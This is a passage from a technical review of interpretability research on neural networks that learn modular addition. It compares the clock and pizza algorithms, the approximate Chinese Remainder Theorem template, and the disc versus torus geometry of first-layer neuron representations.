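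Neurons with equal phases cannot reach this minimum, because their output also contains the waves behind the false peaks at 2a and 2b. For odd p, the best such group removes only two thirds of the loss at its frequency, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. Squared error therefore favors balanced phase differences once neurons interact, as the maximum-margin theorem does at the end of training. However, Kunin and colleagues assume for simplicity that the whole group becomes active at once, and their theorem identifies the lowest loss without proving that training reaches it. Squared error also differs from cross-entropy in that it penalizes any departure from the target, while cross-entropy can keep falling as long as the correct answer scores highest.

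### Attention and width

None of these analyses of modular addition includes trainable attention, so their equations do not contain Zhong and colleagues' attention rate α. Kunin and colleagues also apply their theory to a simplified attention-only transformer, but its task is to fit a linear relationship to examples in its input.

The shared-weight network is close to a transformer with α = 0, since uniform attention also adds embeddings from one table. In that case the theory predicts the pizza algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues found it in their experiments. For larger α, the attention weights on the inputs can depend on both a and b. When they do, a neuron's pre-activation is no longer a wave in a plus a wave in b, so the rule about its two input phases does not directly apply.

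The theories also don't explain why wider networks learned the pizza algorithm at higher attention rates. Width in these theories is only the number of neurons. Adding neurons leaves every phase difference at zero in a network with shared weights, while in one with separate weights it balances the phase differences more evenly, which brings the logits closer to the clock's.

Extending the theories to attention would take more than adding α to the existing equations. If all the weights start very small, the scores that determine the attention shares are even smaller, because each score is a product of several weights. Every head then gives the two inputs nearly equal shares, whatever the value of α. In Zhong and colleagues' formula, α at first changes only the size of these shares, which are each about 1 at α = 0 and one half at α = 1. The earliest stage of training would therefore favor averaging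 at every value of α. This may be why Zhong and colleagues saw pizza-like patterns early in a network with ordinary attention, although their initial weights may not have been small enough for the argument to hold. Any effect of α on the choice of algorithm would then have to arise later, as the attention scores grow, and would depend on how quickly they grow compared with the neurons' weights.

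## The view that every network runs one abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that all the networks they trained on modular addition follow one algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and that clocks and pizzas are different ways of carrying it out. In the margin and training theories, by contrast, the clock and the pizza are two possible outcomes.

This view bears on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. If it is true, researchers who understand one network already know a good deal about others. Zhong and colleagues reported "qualitatively different algorithms" from a single training set. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe that result as a seeming counterexample to the hypothesis.

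### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. The remainders after division by 7 and by 13 then identify any number from 0 to 90.

For example, 50 + 51 = 101, which leaves 10 after division by 91. The same answer can be found from two smaller sums, one modulo 7 and one modulo 13. Modulo 7, the inputs are 1 and 2, so the answer must leave a remainder of 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer must leave a remainder of 10. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, thirteen meet the first condition (3, 10, 17 and so on) and seven meet the second (10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88), but only 10 meets both.

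A coset here is a set of numbers that share a remainder, and waves can represent cosets. With p = 91, a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so its circle has only 13 positions, each shared by the seven numbers of one coset. A circle with frequency 13 groups the numbers by their remainder modulo 7 in the same way, and the two circles together identify the answer.

McCracken and colleagues initially expected networks to do this whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Instead, networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, along with others that did not, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. This led the researchers to a version of the theorem that does not need factors.

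### Approximate cosets and remapping

A prime modulus has no useful cosets, but a wave can give it approximate ones. With p = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so it has the same value throughout the coset 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. With p = 67, a wave of the same frequency almost repeats every six numbers. If the wave is 1 at 0, it is 0.996 at 6, 0.982 at 12 and 0.892 at 30.

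To define these near-repeats, McCracken and colleagues use a step size d, chosen so that k · d leaves a remainder of 1 after division by p. For p = 59 and k = 17, d is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. Counting in steps of d visits the numbers in their order around the circle. An approximate coset around c is a stretch of that circle:

{c − rd, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + sd}

For c = 25, k = 17 and two steps in each direction, it contains 11, 18, 25, 32 and 39. If k and p share a factor, the members of an exact coset occupy the same position.

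The step size d also lets us compare neurons of different frequencies. Reading cos(w_k a) at a = 0, d, 2d and so on, instead of at 0, 1, 2, turns it into a wave of frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues call this remapping, though their printed definition applies it in the wrong direction. Remapping is valid for frequencies that share no factor with p, because multiplying every number by d preserves sums: da + db = d(a + b).

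They remapped one neuron from each of three networks: Zhong and colleagues' pizza example, their clock example, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers without attention. The three neurons look alike when plotted against a with b fixed at 5. But this plot does little to distinguish clock from pizza, because when b is fixed, the second wave only adds a constant, and every single-frequency neuron produces one wave whatever its phase difference. Remapping changes the frequency but neither phase, so the distance factor remains.

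### One template for both algorithms

The abstract algorithm chooses frequencies at random, and the number it chooses is proportional to log p. For each frequency, it creates neurons whose phases select different approximate cosets that contain the answer. It then adds up the neurons' outputs.

Take 5 + 20 = 25 with p = 59 and the three circles of Zhong and colleagues' pizza network:

| Frequency | Step size | Numbers within two steps of 25 |
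|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 44, 5, 25, 45, 6 |
| 17 | 7 | 11, 18, 25, 32, 39 |
| 44 | 55 | 33, 29, 25, 21, 17 |

Only 25 is in all three sets. The exact theorem intersects the sets, whereas a network adds scores, so a wrong candidate that is close on one circle ends up with a lower total because it scores worse on the others.

The clock fits this template because its logit on each circle falls steadily with the number of steps from the right answer. The pizza multiplies that logit by the distance factor, which is the same for every candidate, so the candidates keep their order. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard graph algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

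McCracken and colleagues also prove that ReLU neurons with sinusoidal pre-activations are active only on approximate cosets. This condition is easy to meet, because the definition lets r and s be as large as p. A cosine is positive on about half of any circle, and half a circle counts as an approximate coset. They acknowledge that every sinusoid satisfies the theorem, so they devote most of the paper to showing that neurons are sinusoids.

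### How many frequencies are enough

Theorem 4.7 estimates how many frequencies the template needs. It assumes that a network has m random frequencies of equal strength, so the correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer trails by more than δm if:

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin parameter δ of 0.1, the numerator is 8.155 + 3.219 = 11.374 and the denominator is 2.447. The network therefore needs more than 4.65 frequencies, so at least five. With five, the correct answer scores 5 and leads by more than 0.5. According to McCracken and colleagues, earlier networks with learned embeddings were found to use three to seven frequencies.

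The argument behind the formula is geometric. A wrong answer x places from the correct one loses 1 − cos(w_k x) on the circle with frequency k, or about half the square of the angle between them. It comes within δm of the correct score only if all m angles are small at once. The chance of this is roughly the volume of a small m-dimensional ball as a share of all possible combinations of angles. Counting x and −x together leaves about p/2 cases, so the chance that any wrong answer comes too close is at most about:

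p / (2 · Γ(m/2 + 1)) · (δm/2π)^(m/2)

Here Γ(m/2 + 1) extends the factorial of m/2 to half-integers. Each extra frequency reduces this chance by a large factor, so a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough.

The theorem is an estimate, described in the appendix as a heuristic. Its last step uses a rough approximation that makes the requirement stricter. For p = 59 and δ = 0.1, the expression above gives success probabilities of about 77 percent for three frequencies, 94 percent for four and 98 percent for five. Networks with three or four circles are therefore less surprising than the final formula suggests.

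The assumption that frequencies are independent is doubtful. MLPs trained with p = 91 were less likely to learn frequency 1 or 4 if they learned frequency 2. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network paired each main circle with a weaker one at twice its frequency. The template does not explain why doubled frequencies are less likely in the MLPs but appear in the pizza network.

A more serious limitation for the comparison is that the theorem uses the clock's logits, which have no distance factor. On the pizza network's three main circles, the clock formula gives a margin of 1.06, but the pizza formula gives only 0.07 when the inputs differ by 26, well below the 0.3 required for δ = 0.1. The theorem shows that a few frequencies can be enough for a clock, but a pizza may need more frequencies, or corrections, to reach the same margin on every pair.

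### The evidence from trained networks

McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with one to four hidden layers, and transformers with one to four layers at attention rates of 0 and 1. They used a grid of ten learning rates and a range of weight decays, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then fitted formulas to the neurons' pre-activations, replaced the neurons with these formulas, and measured accuracy again. A combination passed only if all ten networks still had perfect accuracy, and large parts of the grid passed.

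Single-frequency waves closely fitted the first-layer neurons in networks of every depth, with or without attention. Sums of such waves also fitted the later layers of MLPs, but fitting the later layers of transformers required additional waves in a + b, the kind that appear in the clock's logits.

For odd p, the clock and pizza formulas both rank the correct answer first, so replacing neurons with their fits could change how the logits depend on distance without changing accuracy. The fits may also leave out secondary waves inside the neurons that matter. In another experiment, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, and these waves were most noticeable in the narrower networks. Yip and colleagues' network, in which such a wave moved the logits towards the clock formula, had 512 neurons.

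The first-layer fits do challenge the original account of the clock. If attention multiplied the two inputs' waves, the neurons after it should receive waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues modeled these neurons with such second-order terms, but McCracken and colleagues found that a wave in a plus a wave in b is enough to fit the first-layer neurons. This claim about how networks compute goes further than the template, which a network that multiplies would also fit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues start from this claim in their argument about the shape of first-layer representations.

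McCracken and colleagues also trained transformers with moduli up to 4,013 and MLPs with moduli up to 4,999, and logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies, as the theorem suggests. With the same ρ and δ as before, the theorem gives nine frequencies at p = 4,013, out of 2,006 available. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports nearly identical constants for the clock and pizza architectures. If so, the number of frequencies in a network is almost no help in telling which of the two it resembles.

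As the modulus grew, though, the networks also became wider and were trained with lower learning rates and weaker weight decay. The transformers' weight decay fell from 0.0001 at p = 59 to 0.000006 at p = 4,013. Such settings can affect the number of frequencies a network uses. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports that strong weight decay concentrates a network on two or three dominant frequencies, while a different penalty on the weights' norm spreads it over many. Sager and colleagues likewise found networks that spread their dependence over more frequencies than a reference network. McCracken and colleagues also saw the count change with the number of neurons, and say they do not fully understand the effect.

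The evidence from exact cosets is mixed. Across 5,000 networks trained with p = 66 = 2 × 3 × 11, every architecture learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies. McCracken and colleagues call this strong evidence for their algorithm. But in MLPs trained from 100,000 random seeds with p = 91, all frequencies were about equally common, including the multiples of 7 and 13, just as they were with the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues also call this strong evidence, because it suggests that networks do the same thing with prime and composite moduli. Their algorithm is equally compatible with both results, so neither tests it severely. The results may differ because of the size of the cosets. With p = 66, frequencies 22 and 33 have circles with only three and two positions, and MLPs used noticeably fewer neurons for them.

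In the appendix, McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside as non-circular. In one MLP with p = 91, two principal components of the embedding formed a circle if they had the same frequency and a more complicated curve otherwise. McCracken and colleagues conclude that the non-circular shapes come from pairing components of different circles. If this holds generally, Zhong and colleagues' filter rejected many networks that do use circles, but McCracken and colleagues showed it in only one network.

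### From half of p to log p

McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs on one-hot inputs, which represent each number as a list of p entries with a single 1, fed directly to the neurons. With one hidden layer and p between 59 and 66, the networks learned about p/2 frequencies, which is nearly all of them. The maximum-margin network of Morwani and colleagues also uses every frequency. When McCracken and colleagues added a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding, their networks learned only a handful. The researchers could not explain this sharp change.

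"We don't know why it occurs," they write, and they ask whether training proceeds differently or whether the networks learn something that everyone has missed. Theorem 4.7 can't settle the question, because it shows that a few frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin, and this is also true for the one-hot networks, which learn every frequency.

The effect of the embedding is especially puzzling because the embedding does not let the network compute any new functions. Multiplying the embedding table by the first layer's weights gives a one-hot network that computes exactly the same function. The cause must therefore lie in how training selects among these functions, including how weight decay measures their size.

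Later papers report similar contrasts. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes an MLP that learned every frequency and a transformer that learned a sparse set that varied with the random seed. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained both kinds of network with p = 97. About four frequencies held 90 percent of the Fourier power in the transformer's embedding, while the one-hot MLP needed 45 of its 48 frequencies to reach 99 percent. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports that recurrent networks used six to eight frequencies, and leaves the cause of the sparsity to future work. An embedding doesn't always concentrate the power so strongly. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five frequencies held 98.5 percent of the energy in a transformer's embedding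 but only about 75 percent in the embeddings of MLPs.

One possible cause is weight decay. When two weight tables are multiplied together, shrinking both penalizes the number and strength of the directions their product uses, and every frequency takes up at least two directions. When Mehendale and Chopra wrote the first layer of their one-hot MLP as a product of two tables, the layer's effective rank, a measure of how many directions it uses, fell only from 105 to 89. This does not rule out the explanation, because their weight decay was weak and their squared-error loss favors keeping every frequency. By their calculation, leaving out one frequency would change the outputs of a perfectly trained network by about 14 percent.

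Mehendale and Chopra's trained transformers needed only about eight directions of the embedding, yet none of the five transformers they limited to 16 directions from the start grokked. The networks seem to need more directions during training than the final solution uses.

The training theories suggest another possible cause, which remains a conjecture. The one-hot network of He and colleagues had 512 neurons for 11 frequencies. With that many neurons, random starting weights will almost certainly leave at least one neuron with each frequency, and the neurons did cover all 11. With a learned embedding, all the neurons take their input from the same table, so a frequency that grows early in the table becomes stronger for every neuron at once. A few frequencies could then crowd out the rest. A second hidden layer might link the first-layer neurons in a similar way.

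### What the template leaves open

The template predicts neurons with one frequency each, a small number of frequencies and a score that peaks at the right answer. It does not cover attention rate or width, the two settings that moved the boundary between clock and pizza in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. It constrains phases only by requiring the neurons to pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. Neurons with φ_L = φ_R can do this, and so can neurons whose two phases vary independently, but only the first arrangement produces a distance factor.

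McCracken and colleagues plotted the phase φ_L against the phase φ_R for neurons that shared a frequency and found an even grid in only about half of the cases. The other cases looked irregular, and the researchers are not sure why.

They do not claim to predict which circuit appears, and they say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. Their reply to Zhong and colleagues concerns the level at which to look for universality. They argue that earlier work used "algorithm" for the computation within one frequency. They reserve the word for the strategy of the whole network, because that is where they find the same solution across architectures and seeds. On this view, clocks and pizzas can coexist without contradicting universality, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

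McCracken and colleagues borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the method it uses and from the physical realization of that method. They place their approximate theorem at the first level. That choice is reasonable, but it concedes much of what Zhong and colleagues claimed, because clock and pizza could still differ in method, which is what Zhong and colleagues meant by different algorithms.

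Chughtai, Chan and Nanda drew a similar distinction in 2023 after studying groups besides modular addition. According to their abstract, they could characterize the whole family of circuits that networks learn, but the precise circuits in a given network were arbitrary. McCracken and colleagues are more optimistic. They conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will turn up for every finite group, because other researchers had found circuits based on cosets in networks that learned to combine permutations. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (2026), a later paper, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues report a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem in networks trained on groups built from several copies of addition modulo a prime.

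Someone who knows that a network follows the template can expect to find a handful of circles and guess roughly how many. To predict which pairs of inputs the network is most likely to get wrong, they would also need to know how it combines the two points on each circle.

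## The view that clock and pizza networks share one geometry

McCracken and colleagues hold that clock and pizza can be different circuits that carry out one strategy. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, an overlapping group, go further in a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They argue that transformers with uniform attention and those with learned attention combine the two points on one circle in the same way. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, an earlier workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, had already called the two circuits equivalent.

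### One shape for each frequency

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat all the neurons of one frequency as a single object. For each neuron in the first ReLU layer, they record the pre-activation for every pair of inputs in a p × p table. They use a two-dimensional Fourier transform to split each table into waves, then group the neurons by their strongest frequency.

If 100 neurons share a frequency, their pre-activations for each pair of inputs form a point in 100-dimensional space. For p = 59 there are 3,481 such points. If every neuron has the single-frequency form, the points span at most four dimensions, although without that constraint they could span all 100.

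### Theorem 4.1: a disc or a torus

As before, write x for the angle w_k a and y for w_k b. A single-frequency neuron then has the pre-activation cos(x + φ_L) + cos(y + φ_R). The identity cos(x + φ) = cos x cos φ − sin x sin φ turns this into:

cos φ_L · cos x − sin φ_L · sin x + cos φ_R · cos y − sin φ_R · sin y

The waves depend only on the inputs and are the same for every neuron, while the numbers that multiply them depend only on the neuron. Four coordinates therefore determine all 100 pre-activations:

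(cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y)

The first two coordinates trace a circle as a varies, and the last two trace another circle as b varies. Because a and b vary independently, the four coordinates together trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Now suppose that φ_L and φ_R have the same value φ within each neuron. The expression simplifies to:

cos φ · (cos x + cos y) − sin φ · (sin x + sin y)

Two coordinates are now enough:

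(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y)

This is the sum of the two input points, which is twice the average that the pizza algorithm uses. Over all pairs of inputs, these sums spread across a disc of radius 2.

Theorem 4.1 expresses both results as ranks. The rank of a table is the smallest number of coordinates whose weighted sums reproduce every entry. Equal phases give rank 2 and the disc, and independent phases give rank 4 and the torus. The theorem assumes that the phases come from a continuous range, so different neurons almost surely have different phases. It also assumes at least two neurons. Two are enough for the disc, but the torus needs four because a table with fewer than four columns can't have rank 4.

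The disc is a projection of the torus, much as a shadow is a projection of a solid object. Adding the matching coordinates of the two circles turns a torus point into a disc point:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄)

Every pair of inputs lies √2 from the center on the torus, but after projection onto the disc, its distance from the center is twice the distance factor. With p = 59 and k = 1, that distance is 2 for the pair (5, 5) and 0.05 for (20, 49).

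The projection also discards the order of the inputs, since (a, b) and (b, a) map to the same point, but addition doesn't depend on order. If p is an odd prime, no other pairs coincide, so the 3,481 torus points become 1,770 disc points. The disc therefore still contains the information needed for every answer, but the points for nearly opposite inputs are crowded around the center.

Real networks can fall between a disc and a torus. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that the neurons are equally strong and their phase sums are evenly spread. Let r be the distance from the center in the margin calculation, which is 1 if all neurons have the same phase difference and 0 if the phase differences balance out. The two largest principal components then account for (1 + r)/2 of the variance, and two weaker ones account for the rest. A perfect disc (r = 1) has two components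 with 50 percent each, and a balanced torus (r = 0) has four with 25 percent each. Any variation in the phase difference raises the rank to 4, so for a trained network, the share of variance in the two weaker components is more useful than the rank.

### Why the clock's circle cannot appear at this stage

If attention output the clock's point, (cos(x + y), sin(x + y)), the neurons would receive waves in a + b, and all pairs (a, b) with the same answer would map to the same point on a circle.

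The pre-activation of a single-frequency neuron is a function of a plus a function of b. For any fixed a, cos(x + y) averages to zero over all values of b, so it is uncorrelated with every function of a alone and, by symmetry, with every function of b alone. A weighted sum of single-frequency pre-activations therefore cannot reproduce any part of the clock's circle, however many neurons it includes.

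Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The network still needs waves in a + b to find the answer, but on their account these waves arise mainly after the first ReLU. In their workshop abstract on unifying the two interpretations, they describe both kinds of transformer as having pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in the later layers and logits.

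The mathematics is sound, but the single-frequency form by definition excludes multiplication, so the conclusion depends on how well real neurons fit that form. The main evidence is McCracken and colleagues' close fits to first-layer neurons, although under learned attention some neurons also contain a wave in a + b.

### Four ways of bringing the inputs together

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four architectures with p = 59 to test which shapes appear. All four use the same table of 128-dimensional embeddings for both input numbers.

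- The summing network adds the two embeddings and feeds the result to the ReLU layer.
- The concatenating network places the embeddings side by side, so each neuron has separate weights for a and b.
- The uniform-attention transformer is the architecture of Zhong and colleagues with α = 0.
- The learned-attention transformer is the same architecture with α = 1.

The networks trained on 90 percent of the pairs, in batches of 59. The learned-attention transformers had three times the learning rate of the uniform-attention ones and 25 times the weight decay. These settings also differ from those of Zhong and colleagues, who used all the training pairs in every update and a different form of weight decay. A similarity between the new transformers might therefore not hold for the original clock and pizza networks.

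The most direct evidence therefore comes from the two networks that Zhong and colleagues released, which McCracken and colleagues identify as Model A (pizza) and Model B (clock). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used principal component analysis and found that, in both networks, two components explained over 99 percent of the variance in a frequency's pre-activations. By the calculation above, r must then be over 0.98, so a neuron's two phases typically differ by no more than about 11 degrees.

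Two components would also be enough for the clock's circle, so the percentage alone does not show whether the points form a circle or a disc. On the clock's circle, every pair would lie on the rim. In the clock example, as in the pizza example, the points formed a disc, and pairs near its center barely activated the neurons.

In the concatenating network, by contrast, four components each explained about 25 percent of the variance, as expected from a torus with balanced phases. This agrees with the training theories, in which separate input weights leave the phase difference free.

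Activity after the ReLU divided the networks in the same way. In the summing network and both transformers, the combined activity of the neurons for each frequency was highest when a = b and fell smoothly as the distance between a and b grew. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on distance as a sign of the pizza algorithm. In the concatenating network, the neurons for each frequency were about equally active for all input pairs.

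A third-party summary of the ICLR version of the paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also gives similarity scores between the first layer and three ideal shapes. The scores use centered kernel alignment, which compares the arrangement of two sets of points, ignoring rotation and overall size, and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical.

| Ideal shape | Summing | Uniform attention | Learned attention | Concatenating |
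|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.707 |
| Torus | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.994 |
| Clock's circle | about 0 | about 0 | 0.012 | about 0 |

In the standard linear version of the measure, a perfect disc and a perfect torus score 1/√2, or about 0.707, against each other, so the scores near 0.7 do not mean that the networks are partly one shape and partly the other. The transformers' torus scores are almost exactly 0.707 times their disc scores. The small departures from a perfect disc must therefore come from other waves in the pre-activations, not from a torus-like spread of phases.

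### Where the neurons respond most strongly

Because the phases determine the shape, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could compare architectures by their phases alone. They define a phase alignment distribution by a sampling procedure:

1. Train a network from random starting weights.
2. Choose one of its neurons at random.
3. Record the pair (a, b) that activates this neuron most strongly.

A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly to two identical inputs, so its recorded pair lies on the diagonal a = b. A neuron with k = 1 and phases of −90 and 90 degrees peaks at the pair (15, 44) for p = 59. This pair is 29 steps from the diagonal, the maximum possible distance, where each step changes one input by 1 and inputs wrap around.

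They also estimated each neuron's center of mass, which is the average position of the input pairs, weighted by how strongly each pair activates the neuron. Both methods gave similar results. The summing network's neurons peaked exactly on the diagonal, as its architecture requires for single-frequency neurons. The two transformers' neurons stayed close to the diagonal, with slightly more spread under learned attention, and the concatenating network's neurons were widely scattered.

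Even uniform attention allows some spread, because of the skip connection around the attention step.

To measure the differences, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that works from samples. A function called a kernel scores how close two points are, from 1 for identical points down towards 0 for distant ones. If K₁ and K₂ are the average scores within each sample and K₁₂ is the average score between a point of one and a point of the other, then:

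MMD² = K₁ + K₂ − 2K₁₂

If the distributions are identical, the three averages are equal and the discrepancy is zero. The table gives the values for every pair of architectures. The first two columns of numbers compare the recorded pairs, and the last two compare only the recorded pairs' distances from the diagonal.

| Architectures | Peak | Center of mass | Peak, distance from diagonal | Center of mass, distance from diagonal |
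|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| Summing and uniform attention | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.303 | 0.773 |
| Summing and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.389 | 0.752 |
| Learned attention and concatenating | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.570 | 0.639 |
| Uniform attention and concatenating | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.632 | 0.702 |
| Summing and concatenating | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.951 | 0.915 |

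The two transformers are the closest pair in every column. By the peak measure, the discrepancy between them is less than a fifth of that between either one and the concatenating network. The difference is small but statistically significant. Every p-value was below 0.01 in permutation tests, which shuffle the two samples together to see how large a discrepancy chance would produce.

It is less clear where the summing network belongs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe it as nearly the same as the transformers, and the first two columns support this. But in the last column, both transformers are farther from the summing network than from the concatenating one. The kernel may exaggerate this gap, because the kernel's width depends on the typical distance between the sampled points. If most of them lie near the diagonal, a shift of a few steps can count as a large difference.

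The distributions also pool neurons from many networks. Two architectures could have similar distributions overall even if individual networks varied a great deal.

The paper's main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but its appendix describes 703 networks of each architecture, or 2,812 in all. The appendix's count is more likely if the groups were equal in size, since 703 is not divisible by four. The appendix also gives the hidden layer's size as 1,024 neurons in one place and 512 in another.

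For the two transformers, the caption of Figure 5 gives discrepancies of 0.0237 for the peak and 0.0181 for the center of mass, whereas Table 1 gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same distributions. The summary of the published version repeats the total of 703 and the caption's values, so publication does not seem to have resolved either point. The transformers are the closest pair with either set of values.

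The formula for the center of mass weights each pair by the absolute value of the pre-activation, which leaves the center undefined for an ideal single-frequency neuron. Moving both inputs halfway around the circle changes the sign of the pre-activation but not its absolute value, so opposite positions cancel. The actual measurement presumably used the activity after the ReLU, which does not have this problem.

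### Counting holes

In networks with more than one hidden layer, the single-frequency form no longer describes every neuron, so phases are not enough to identify the shapes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore used Betti numbers, which count features of a shape that do not change when it is stretched or bent. The first three count separate pieces, independent loops and enclosed cavities, respectively.

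| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A set of 3,481 separate points has no loops of its own. A technique called persistent homology joins points that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance and tracks the holes that appear and close. Holes that last over a wide range of distances probably belong to the underlying shape.

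Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this to networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 random seeds for each model. In the first layer, the summing network and both transformers mostly had discs, and the concatenating network had a torus. From the second layer on, the summing network and the transformers had either a disc or a circle, while the concatenating network had a circle. The two transformers gave nearly identical results at every depth, except that the one with learned attention had fewer discs in the later layers.

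The answers form a circle, since a and b should now matter only through their sum. A torus already has the loops needed for this, but a disc has none, so the network must make a hole at the disc's center. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore consider the concatenating network more efficient.

The method also classified some of the logits as discs, but every one checked by hand had a hole that was too small for the method to detect. Pizza logits would have such a small hole. For one circle with p = 59, they form a ring whose inner radius is 2.7 percent of its outer radius, because the smallest distance factor is 0.027.

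Clock logits form a thin circle and pizza logits form a wide ring. Both shapes have one piece, one loop and no cavity, so Betti numbers, which count these features, cannot distinguish the two algorithms by their logits. The ring's width does distinguish them because it measures how much the logits depend on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report rings with visible width for the summing network and both transformers, and a nearly uniform circle for the concatenating network.

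The similarity scores in the summary also suggest that the logits of the summing network and both attention networks depend on distance less than the pizza formula predicts. Logits that followed the pizza formula exactly would score 0.81 by the linear measure, and clock logits would score 1. Compared with an ideal circle, the logits scored 0.926 for the summing network, 0.940 for uniform attention, 0.941 for learned attention and 0.986 for the concatenating network. Yip and colleagues found the same weaker dependence in a network that averaged its inputs.

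### One map from the torus to the circle

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer a hypothesis that covers all four architectures. The circular embeddings of a and b together already form a torus, and the correct answers form a circle. Modular addition is then a map from one to the other:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

These are the angle-addition identities in another notation. On this view, the networks all approximate the same map but differ in how they divide it into steps. The concatenating network keeps the torus until the ReLU layer, while the other three flatten it into a disc before that layer.

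This map starts at a torus and ends at a circle in any network that has circular embeddings and scores answers by their position on a circle, whichever algorithm the network uses. The hypothesis becomes informative when it describes the intermediate shapes, and the experiments found two different ones.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues broaden the universality hypothesis to cover both shapes. They suggest that networks may learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. A disc and a torus can then count as versions of one structure, even though only the disc places nearly opposite inputs close to the center.

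Zhong and colleagues mainly distinguished uniform from learned attention, whereas the first-layer shapes separate the concatenating network from the other three architectures. Theorem 4.1 explains this division using the neurons' phases, but it takes those phases as given. To predict the shape, a theory would also have to explain why training with learned attention keeps each neuron's two phases nearly equal when the architecture allows them to differ.

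## Whether trained clock and pizza networks really differ

Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe one, yet both groups examined the same trained network, Model B, the transformer with learned attention that serves as the example of the clock. Other researchers have not settled on either view. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still presents the clock as the algorithm of the standard transformer. Nguyen's *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that the task has several solutions, and also cites the work that unifies them. No independent group appears to have re-analyzed Model B.

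### Same outputs or same representations

Zhong and colleagues classify networks by their outputs, so a network runs the pizza algorithm if its logits contain the distance factor, whatever circuit produces them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare representations instead. They count two networks as running the same algorithm if their first-layer pre-activations form the same shape, or if one shape is a linear projection of the other.

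There are reasons for both choices. Zhong and colleagues note that trained circuits can be more complicated than their formulas and still show the distance factor. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the clock and the pizza are supposed to differ at the attention step, so any difference should appear in the neurons just after it.

The two definitions classify Model B differently:

| Network | First-layer pre-activations | Correct logits, one circle at a time |
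|---|---|---|
| Model A (uniform attention) | Disc | Depend strongly on a − b |
| Model B (learned attention) | Disc | Depend mainly on a + b |
| Concatenating network | Torus | Depend little on a − b |

Model B has the same first-layer shape as Model A, but its logits are more like those of the concatenating network. It doesn't strictly fit either original description, because its logits don't depend on distance as the pizza's do, and its first layer lacks the circle of a + b values that the clock requires.

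This gap exists because Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by its output but the clock by an operation, multiplying the two inputs' waves. A network that does not multiply them and has no distance factor in its output is neither. They found such a network, which had no attention and received the two embeddings side by side. They described its logit pattern as similar to the clock's but not the same, and left it for future work.

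### What a disc allows

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from the disc that the logits must depend on a − b. The neurons of one frequency respond weakly to distant pairs, and the output weights are the same for every pair, so the logits should also be weak for distant pairs.

They are right for an ideal disc and neurons without added constants. Halving a ReLU neuron's pre-activation halves its output. Moving a pair's average halfway to the center of the disc therefore halves the activity of every neuron of that frequency, which halves the circle's contribution to every logit, whatever the output weights are.

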